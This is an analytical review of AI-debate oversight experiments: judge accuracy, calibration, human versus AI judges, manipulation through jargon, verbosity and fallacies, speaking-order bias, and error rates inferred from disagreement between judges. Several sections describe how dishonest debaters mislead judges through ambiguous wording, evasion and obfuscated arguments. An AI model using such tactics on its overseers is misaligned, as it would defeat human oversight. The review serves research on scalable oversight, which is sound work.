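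In one debate, two debaters argued over whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. One cited the Concorde airliner and a ban in 1973. The other insisted that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can tell that this is wrong, but one who doesn't has to decide which of two confident accounts to believe.

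Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. For a third group of 89, the final question was about a related subject that the debate hadn't covered. If these judges had learned something general, such as that supersonic airliners existed, they should have done better on this question too. Their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the final figure was not significantly better than chance. The benefit may carry over to related questions, but this sample is too small to establish that.

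### Protecting right answers

A judge can improve by correcting wrong answers or by holding on to right ones. The table shows how often judges in the two studies did each, calculated from their changes of mind. The first two rows cover only mainstream judges. The change in sceptics' answers did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

| Judges and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
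|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, or only slightly more often, but far fewer judges in debates abandoned right answers. When a consultant in the COVID-19 study argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer, so a judge who already believes it hears a reply to every argument against it. Still, more than half of the judges who started a debate with the wrong answer kept it, even though one debater had argued for the right answer for three rounds.

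### A real gain that ends near chance

Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debates on technology and 53 were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If judges had switched at random, only about 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would have been corrections, because more judges started out wrong than right. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

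After debate, the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were right 53 times out of 92, which is not much better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. Debate can improve accuracy and still leave it near chance because these judges started well below 50%. The study deliberately balanced two kinds of judge, erroneous and grounded. On the specific questions, debate raised the erroneous judges' accuracy from 20% to 44% and the grounded judges' accuracy from 62% to 70%.

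The average accuracy therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit and can't be taken as the accuracy of human judges in general. If a quarter of the judges had been erroneous instead of about half, the same results within each group would have given a final accuracy of about 64%.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison. The two groups finished 9 points apart, with a confidence interval from about −6 to +24, and the group that finished ahead had started 10 points behind. The answer key may also contain mistakes, since no experts checked the statements. For example, the study counts as true a general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which is questionable unless simple structures count as organs.

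### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. For the last two, the starting figure is the debate group's accuracy before the debate. The figure for Parrish and colleagues excludes abstentions and comes from the condition with the weaker incentive to abstain.

| Experiment | Evidence the judge could check | Without or before debate | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
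| Parrish and colleagues | The text, for five minutes | 81% | Not tested | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters' citations | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | None beyond what they knew | 41% | 49% | 58% |

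Debate helped most when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked and software verified their quotations. Under those conditions, a dishonest debater can quote selectively but can't invent a passage. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. The debaters in the technology study could do something similar by denying that an aircraft worked.

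Prior beliefs matter too, because a judge who starts with a false belief has to give it up as well as learn the answer, while one who starts at 50% only has to learn the answer. The judges of the fictional stories started with no false beliefs about them.

The judges also differed. Those in the study by Khan and colleagues practised for weeks and passed a selection process, and those in the study by Michael and colleagues were mostly experienced debaters who learned the right answer after every session. Judges in the technology study were members of the public who each judged one debate with no practice. The studies differed in all these ways at once, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 58% and 88% each difference explains.

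### When the adviser is usually right

A judge who always agrees with a consultant who is wrong half the time does no better than chance, but an ordinary AI model is right much more often than that consultant.

The COVID-19 study contains enough information to estimate how much this matters. Combining the cases in which the consultant agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges kept responding in the same way, their overall accuracy would depend on how often the consultant was right:

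| Consultant is right | Judge's expected accuracy | Accuracy of always agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

Debate gave 70% accuracy in the same study, so consultancy would have matched it once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a more accurate consultant, judges would have done best by always accepting its answer. This estimate is rough, because judges might trust a consultant more if they knew its record, and a model that makes an honest mistake may argue differently from one instructed to mislead.

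*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to an AI model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly lower than the model's 75%. Half of them had first read an AI-written argument for each answer, which is roughly a one-round debate. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but reading the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

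When the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more often right. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating, but the cases where the model is wrong matter most for oversight.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these didn't help. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and ten people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%.

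Individual accuracy varied much more among the ten people without AI help (a standard deviation of 12 points) than among those who saw GPT-4's answer with no research suggestions (4 points). Two of the ten got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer. Ten people are too few to conclude much, but the pattern is what one would expect if the AI's answer pulled people towards the same verdicts, making them agree more without making them more accurate.

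Researching the answers also made people more confident in GPT-4, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. *Confirmation bias* suggests that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. For example, someone might confirm that GPT-4 had translated one word correctly and then trust its translation of the whole sentence. People were still somewhat critical, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. But 20 minutes with a search engine should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers.

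Neither experiment tested a full debate, so neither shows that debate fails with a usually reliable adviser. The same paper casts doubt on an earlier, more hopeful study, in which people working with a chatbot did better than the people or the chatbot alone. In that study, participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to be right on factual questions. Participants may have succeeded mostly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to the rest. That strategy will stop working once the chatbot knows everything they know.

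### What a judge's confidence adds

In the human debates that Michael and colleagues studied, judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 points in human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, debate judges tended to be underconfident. But when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Judges of human debates were right in 84% of cases and averaged about −0.76 on the logarithmic scoring rule, excluding the penalty for long debates. With the same accuracy, they would have averaged −0.63 if they had always claimed 84% confidence. Judges of human consultancies were right in 74% of cases, but they were so overconfident that they averaged about −1, the same as someone who says 50% every time.

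The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were instead underconfident in debates. Discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, on which judges were right 94% of the time. They may have been better calibrated partly because their task was easier for them, since people often underestimate themselves on easy questions and overestimate themselves on hard ones. The response scale also stopped at 95%, so judges could not report higher confidence than that.

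On COVID-19 claims, judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially above 80% confidence. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better and consultancy judges did much worse. The rating scale may explain some of this, since some judges gave confidence ratings below 40, which can't be read as probabilities.

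In the technology study, judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after a debate, and their accuracy also rose. After a consultancy, which uses a single adviser, confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, but accuracy fell slightly. Judges can therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, so a rise in confidence is not evidence that a protocol is working.

Carro and colleagues combined judges from their debate and group-discussion experiments, who were right 61.3% of the time overall. More confident verdicts were more accurate, but even those with a confidence of at least 85 were right only 75% of the time. These made up 27.6% of cases, so the remaining verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time.

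Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy only from 74% to 75%, so an even stricter threshold might not help much. Discarding uncertain verdicts also removes the questions that judges find hardest, which are often the ones they need an oversight method for.

### Human and AI judges compared

Three of these studies gave similar tasks to human and AI judges. In the hidden-story debates, humans were right 88% of the time and the best AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, 76%. After consultancy, the figures were 78% and 54%. The AI judge was also overconfident where humans were underconfident. But GPT-4-Turbo is far less capable than the models available in late 2026, so these results don't show that people would still outperform AI judges.

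The technology study used newer models as judges, and after debate most of them were much more accurate than the human judges, who were right 57.6% of the time. The models were also well ahead before debate because they already knew many of the facts. Without debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, narrowly missing statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The paper's conclusion that debate helps humans but not weaker AI models refers to the change in each judge's accuracy, rather than to which judges are more accurate after debate.

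Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs by instructing the models to hold them. Debate then slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 13% to 8%, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Misinformed humans had improved from 20% to 44%. These results don't fairly compare the open-mindedness of humans and models, because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have confused the models by also telling them to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons.

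After debates on COVID-19 claims, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, about as often as two AI judges without personas, GPT-4o (69.8%) and the small model Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%). GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it a persona based on a participant's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, provided the debaters also knew the persona.

Human and AI judges were equally accurate but often reached different verdicts. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judge in 68% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated, so the human and the AI shared some mistakes but made many different ones. Giving GPT-4o personas based on the participants didn't increase agreement, which was 66%. An AI judge trained or prompted to replace a human could therefore match the human's accuracy and still reward different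 arguments.

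## How presentation and speaking order sway judges of AI debates

In several AI debate experiments, judges chose the wrong side mainly because the honest debater made a weak case. Judges may also choose wrongly because the dishonest debater presents its case better. To measure that effect, experimenters have to change how one debater argues while keeping the facts of the dispute the same, and do this separately for the honest and dishonest sides.

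### Four manipulations in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four short mysteries with known culprits, taken from a puzzle website. In one, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One AI debater accused the culprit, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The other accused Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest with a baggy suit and large pockets. Each debater gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. They could use anything in the story but could not invent evidence. Judges saw only the debate, not the story, and each debate ran about 600 to 830 words.

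Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for 68 debates in all. The manipulated debates applied each of four manipulations to either the true or the false side, in two versions each. The table shows what the manipulated side did and how far judges moved towards it.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 points | .105 |
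| Fallacies | Used one of seven common fallacies, such as pretending there were only two possible explanations | 7.1 points | .201 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | .201 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | .052 |

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online, paid them a small bonus for naming the culprit, and excluded 31 who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about. The remaining 369 each judged one debate, which was manipulated for 297 of them and plain for 72.

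When all four manipulations were pooled, judges shifted towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four effects was statistically significant individually, since only about 75 people saw each manipulation, and the four did not differ detectably in strength (p = .956). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these manipulations work as a group, but almost none about which works best.

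Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Moving the manipulation from one speaker to the other therefore changed about 17 verdicts in every 100, which is twice the 8.6 points. The published figures imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the true side used the manipulation and 43% when the false side did.

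Overall, judges were right only about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the plain debates. That accuracy is lower than in any of the earlier experiments with human judges, although the debaters had to stick to the facts. The judges were members of the public reading a single short debate, and the experimenters had deliberately chosen a plausible innocent suspect. A judge who finds both cases about equally convincing is presumably easier to sway, so the same tricks might have less effect in a debate with a clearer answer.

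### What the 8.6 points measure

Liu and colleagues built each manipulated debate by regenerating only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain version. When one debater used a fallacy, the other didn't respond to it, so judges never heard the criticism that debate is supposed to supply. They write that presentation can influence judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opposing side in these debates didn't really have that opportunity. The result shows the effect of an unanswered manipulation, which could easily be worse than the effect of one that a capable opponent attacks.

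The verbosity condition has a further problem because the longer side gave a second relevant reason, supported by facts from the story, while the opponent's speeches again stayed the same. A judge who moves towards the side with more evidence and an unanswered argument may be reasoning well. Goldberg and colleagues' padded peer reviews are therefore still the stronger evidence of a bias towards length.

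The manipulations were also selected for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged every debate before any person did, and Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The average attempt at manipulation would probably have less effect than the ones that passed. The 8.6-point figure is therefore probably too high for debaters who happen to write in jargon, but it could be too low for debaters trained to use whatever persuades the judge, because they could try many more versions and test them on the judge they actually face.

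When neither debater used manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used it. Manipulation seems to have helped second speakers a lot but not first speakers. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the 70.8% could be off by ten points in either direction and the pattern may be chance. But the 8.6 points come mainly from comparing manipulated debates with each other, so they are a poor guide to how much a debater would gain by switching from plain argument to manipulation.

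### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% could name the manipulated side, and 11% could also name the type of manipulation. Extra length was the easiest type to identify.

Judges who correctly identified the biased debater had sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). But they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater is probably more willing to call that debater biased. The verdict may therefore explain why they identified the bias, so this difference doesn't show that training people to spot manipulation would protect them. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate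 were no better at resisting it.

Even effective protection against manipulation might not have made these judges more accurate. Those who identified the side using manipulation were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The correct side used the manipulation in half of the debates, so a judge who always spotted it and voted against the side using it would have been right only half the time. Spotting manipulation helps judges find the truth only if dishonest debaters manipulate more than honest ones, or if judges can ignore the manipulation and still weigh the evidence.

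Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated debater. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't improve accuracy. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, although with this many comparisons the difference could be chance (p = .048).

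### Does physical evidence help?

About two-thirds of the judges explained their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for those who relied on anything else, such as opportunity or suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them.

Almost all of the difference comes from the necklace story, where judges who cited physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34 and the rest were right 4 times out of 16. In a story about a missing high-school quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than those who didn't (63% right versus 76%). Only three judges cited it in the other two stories.

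The necklace result may simply reflect that judges cited whichever type of evidence fit the suspect they had already picked. The main physical clue was the dents from Fiona's heels, so judges who thought she was guilty cited physical evidence. Those who suspected the colonel tended to mention that he could have hidden the necklace in his pockets, which the researchers coded as opportunity. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help in mysteries where the solution rests on it, but might do harm where the physical evidence points to an innocent suspect.

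Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from manipulation. In manipulated debates, 69% of judges who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater, slightly more than the 62% of all judges who gave an explanation. A better test would randomly assign some judges a checklist that asks about physical evidence, then compare their accuracy with that of the other judges.

### First speakers and second speakers

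Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where judges were right 75% and 32% of the time. Judges also sided with the manipulated debater 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues say their design separates speaking order from everything else, because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. The table below compiles the paper's results for each story. The accuracy figures cover judges who explained their verdicts. The readers' column covers people who read the full story on the puzzle website and voted one of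 the two suspects guilty, and shows how often they chose the real culprit.

| Story | True side spoke | Human judges right | Readers choosing the culprit | AI judges right, plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

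Story difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why human judges did worse on the last two stories. Readers found one story in each pair easy and the other difficult, and AI judges did better on the pair that human judges found harder. This makes some real advantage for the first speaker more likely, but it isn't conclusive, because the readers saw the whole story instead of a debate about it, and the AI judges may have had their own preferences about order.

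The reported significance level (p < .001) is calculated as if each of the 369 judges provided independent evidence about order, but there were only four stories. Even if order made no difference, the two stories with the true side first would rank as the top two one time in six by chance. Repeating the same four debates with the speeches reversed would show how much of the 22-point gap is due to order.

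Other evidence is mixed on whether speaking first or last is an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) had AI agents discuss a question in turn and then took the majority answer. When the strongest agent spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. But Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because of earlier evidence, from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), that judges can favour the second speaker. The team that speaks last also tends to do well in British Parliamentary tournaments. The direction of the effect may well depend on the format, since the first speaker can frame the dispute and the last can answer without being rebutted.

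Experimenters can control for order effects without knowing which position judges favor. Carro and colleagues made a second copy of each debate with the arguments swapped, so that any preference for the first argument helps the true side as often as the false one. This stops order from distorting the average accuracy, but order can still sway a judge who reads only one copy.

### What people reward when they compare AI answers

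There is far more data on how people choose between two AI answers than on how they judge debates. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. It estimated how the odds of winning changed with each feature of an answer, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers and for the other measured features.

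Answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in length went with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. These effects are small for a single vote. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The effect of length was much larger when both answers were short, at 45% higher odds, or a 59% chance of winning.

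Other collections of votes also show a preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes one in English-language ratings. These findings don't show that length or formatting misleads voters because, as with essays, the longer answer may be better, and bold text may make an answer easier to use. Models that use more formatting also tend to win more votes, as one would expect if better models organise their answers better. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the model rankings for formatting, the rankings agreed slightly less with each of seven tests of ability, though no difference was statistically significant. If formatting had mainly been misleading voters, removing its influence should have improved the agreement.

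The link with bold text was much weaker in longer conversations, falling from 16% higher odds when users voted after one question to 3% when they had asked more than one. The link with vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people stop being impressed by bold text once they engage with what an answer says. However, users decided whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the website's data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting, and that an answer's opening or how quickly it appears may influence them.

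In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of presentation with an experiment rather than voting records. An AI model rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people compared each rewritten answer with a version that lacked the feature, for 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features slightly reduced an answer's chance of being preferred (a correlation of −0.12), though people seemed to like lists.

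In ordinary preference data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. They chose it less often when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of jargon. In the ordinary data, answers with technical terms may often have shown more knowledge of the subject, and people may have been rewarding that knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the detective debates, where jargon moved judges 7 points towards the side that used it, though that effect is statistically uncertain. A difference between the tasks could explain the conflict. People who see the plain and technical versions of an answer side by side can tell that the technical one adds nothing, while a debate judge sees only one version of each case and has to guess how much of its authority comes from the wording. Debate judges may therefore be more easily swayed by jargon, but nobody appears to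 have tested both tasks on the same material.

### Evasive and ambiguous arguments

In the detective debates, the manipulation followed a script and the opponent ignored it. Human debaters in a 2019 OpenAI project could choose their own tactics and respond to their opponent's. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and another a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

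Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this breakdown tended to do worse than one who got to build a case first.

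Barnes and colleagues then tried stricter formats, in which each round focused on one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters turned to ambiguous wording. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that an iceberg in a tub displaces more water when air escapes from it, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, or the ice together with the air inside it, which displaces the same amount. The debater claimed to mean the ice alone if the opponent denied that the iceberg displaced more water, and the ice and air together if the opponent accepted that but denied that the tub would overflow.

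The honest side could expose the switch only by explaining both meanings in very little space to a judge who didn't know the physics. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were sometimes ambiguous too. The team therefore let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent, which couldn't adjust its definitions to suit what came later in the debate.

Barnes and colleagues don't report how often the dishonest side won, so their account can't be compared with the 8.6 points. It is still useful evidence because nobody told these debaters which tricks to use. They found them by trying to win against opponents who could reply.

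Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, also describe what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could present an argument too large for either side to check in full, with a mistake somewhere inside it. The honest debater might be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to find the mistake, and under the rules an argument that nobody could fault counted as correct. A more careful judge would be little help, because the honest debater would have no specific error to show them.

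## An estimate of the error one human verdict carries

Data from conferences, courts and debate tournaments can show only how often judges disagree, so comparing them with experiments on AI debate requires converting disagreement into an error rate.

### From disagreement to error

Suppose two judges decide the same cases independently and each is wrong with probability e. They disagree if the first is wrong and the second right, which has probability e(1 − e), or the other way round, which has the same probability. Therefore:

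disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × disagreement)) / 2

The 2021 NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, so e is (1 − √0.54)/2, or about 13%. The equation has a second solution, 87%, because two judges who are usually wrong also tend to agree. Choosing 13% assumes that the judges do better than chance.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applied the same reasoning to American criminal trials. In 290 trials from 2000 and 2001, researchers asked the judge what verdict they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury disagreed in 23% of the trials, which implies that the juries were right about 87% of the time. A study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s found 20% disagreement, which implies about 89% accuracy. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues) describes the agreement rates as essentially the same,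 despite the gap of almost 50 years.

Spencer treats 87% as an upper limit. Judge and jury hear the same evidence and live in the same community, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that judges share

The formula also assumes that every case is equally likely to mislead a judge. Suppose instead that 46% of papers are so borderline that each committee in effect tosses a coin, while every committee gets the other 54% right. Two committees would still disagree on 23% of papers, but each would be wrong on 23% of them, rather than the 13% the formula gives.

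The average error lies between these two figures if most possible committees would get each paper right. For a given average error, independent committees disagree most when every paper is equally likely to be misjudged, so the average can't be below 13%. If no more than half the committees would get a paper wrong, two of them disagree about it at least as often as a single committee errs, so the average can't be above 23%. If "right" means whatever most committees would decide, then most committees are right by definition, and 13–23% is the error due to noise alone.

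Cases that most judges get wrong add to this error. If every committee misjudged the same 10% of papers, all the disagreement would come from the other 90%. Even if errors were spread evenly over those papers, the total error would be about 24%.

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues can be used to check the conversion from disagreement rate to error rate. GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed in 32% of debates, which implies an error rate of 20% if their mistakes are independent, but each was wrong about 30% of the time. The estimate was too low because they agreed 10 percentage points more often than independent judges with those error rates would have. Two people might share even more mistakes than a person and a model do.

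If the NeurIPS committees shared mistakes to the same extent, their error rate would be 21% instead of 13%. In Spencer's calculations for juries, an excess agreement of 6.5 points similarly lowers estimated accuracy from 87% to 82%, and one of 11.5 points lowers it to 78%.

Comparing judges with an imperfect expert doesn't solve the problem. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) considers reference labels that are right 90% of the time. A classifier that matches 90% of them might be perfect, if it differs only where the labels are wrong, or right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own. Essay-marking studies that treat a senior examiner's mark as correct have the same weakness.

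A third judge would help, but only if the judges' errors are independent. Three judges choosing between two answers can produce eight voting patterns. The frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers, exactly enough to estimate how often each answer is right and how accurate each judge is on each answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, proves that this leaves two possible solutions. Strongly correlated errors can sometimes be detected because they produce impossible estimates, such as an accuracy above 100%, but even small correlations are still a problem for the method. NeurIPS couldn't have used it because each paper had only two committees.

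### Unequal base rates

NeurIPS committees rejected more than three-quarters of papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that two committees choosing at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. Two judges guessing between two equally likely answers would disagree half the time.

When good and bad papers are not equally common, the rate of rejecting good papers can also differ greatly from the rate of accepting bad ones. If the formula's 13% error rate applied equally to good and bad papers, only about 13% of submissions would deserve acceptance, and roughly half of the accepted papers would be mistakes. If instead the number of deserving papers equals the number accepted, the same data imply that a committee rejects 32% of deserving papers and accepts 9% of the others. The overall error rate is then 14.5%, only slightly higher, but a good paper's chance of rejection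 rises from 13% to 32%.

Spencer used ratings of the strength of the evidence and found a similar difference in the trials. The estimates suggest juries convicted 20–25% of defendants who weren't guilty and acquitted 13–14% of those who were. Trial judges would have convicted 37–39% of those who weren't guilty and acquitted only 2–3% of those who were. The overall error rates were much closer, at 15–17% for juries and 12–13% for judges, because nearly three-quarters of the defendants were probably guilty. These are rough estimates from a small sample. They matter for oversight methods in which one AI system criticises another's answer, because accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one can have very different consequences.

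To compare NeurIPS with a debate, we can estimate how often its committees would err if half the papers deserved acceptance. When the two answers are equally common and equally easy to misjudge, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The committees' kappa of 0.34 then implies an error rate of 21%. This assumes that kappa would stay the same at a different acceptance rate, which it might not. The correlation of 0.586 between two committees' average scores gives a similar estimate. If paper quality and reviewers' errors are both normally distributed, a committee picking the better half of the papers would put about 22% in the wrong half. So the 13% figure is probably too low for a question with two equally likely answers, even before allowing for mistakes that every committee makes.

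### One reviewer instead of a committee

The NeurIPS figures are for committees, while a debate may have a single judge. If three reviewers each err independently with probability e and the majority decides, the committee is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. A committee error rate of 13% then implies a rate of 23% for each reviewer, and a committee rate of 21% implies 29%.

Those individual figures are probably too high, because reviewers who discuss a paper and share opinions cancel fewer of each other's errors. Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 reviews suggests that two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.50, not far below the correlation between whole committees. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, that correlation gives a single reviewer an error rate of 25%. A reasonable estimate of the error rate for one reviewer choosing between two equally likely answers is therefore about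 25–29%, not counting any bias that all reviewers share.

### The estimates side by side

The error rates of tournament judges and essay examiners can be compared. For both, an error can only mean a verdict that differs from the average opinion of many judges. Experienced debate judges disagreed on 33% of two-team comparisons, which implies an error rate of 21%. The equivalent task for an examiner is to pick the better of two randomly chosen essays. If marks follow a bell curve, an examiner whose marks correlate with a colleague's at 0.75, as on a typical English A-level paper, will pick the wrong one 17% of the time. For the university history scripts, where the correlation averaged 0.44, the figure is 27%.

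The AI debate figures need no conversion. All are for verdicts after a debate.

| Source | Measurement | Error of one verdict | Main reason it may not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Answers on hidden stories, AI debaters | 12%, observed | Verified quotations; practised, selected judges |
| Michael and colleagues | The same task, human debaters | 16%, observed | Fiction, so no prior beliefs to overcome |
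| Michael and colleagues | The same task, GPT-4 debaters | 22%, observed | GPT-4 was a poor liar |
| Parrish and colleagues | Answers on stories the judge could consult | 22%, observed | Judges could decline to answer |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 30%, observed | One topic on which people had strong views |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about technology | 42%, observed | About half the judges started with a false general belief |
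| Liu and colleagues | Culprits in detective stories | 48%, observed | Four stories; most debates contained manipulation |
| Spencer | Disagreement between jury and trial judge | 13%, or 15–17% with a fuller model | Juries must acquit if in reasonable doubt |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Disagreement between committees | 13%; about 25–29% for one reviewer and even odds | Some disagreements are about taste |
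| Barnes and McPartlon | Disagreement between tournament judges | 21% | Closely matched teams; truth is not the criterion |
| Examiners' marks | Correlation between two examiners | 17% (English), 27% (history) | No correct mark; many pairs are easy |

The converted figures fall inside the range of the observed ones, but this is weak support for either. The conversion tends to give low numbers, since independent judges with an error rate of 30% would disagree 42% of the time, and few institutions would tolerate that for long. The other fields do show that expertise, committees and days of evidence don't bring the error on contested questions close to zero. Error gets close to zero only on tasks such as marking mathematics, where the examiner has the answers.

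### How large the bias is

In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, the 8.6-point shift towards manipulative presentation was somewhat larger than the 6.9-point accuracy gain from debate in Rahman and colleagues' study and about half the 16.3-point gain in Carro and colleagues'. The tasks differed and the shift has a wide confidence interval, so the comparison supports little more than the conclusion that the effects are of the same order of magnitude.

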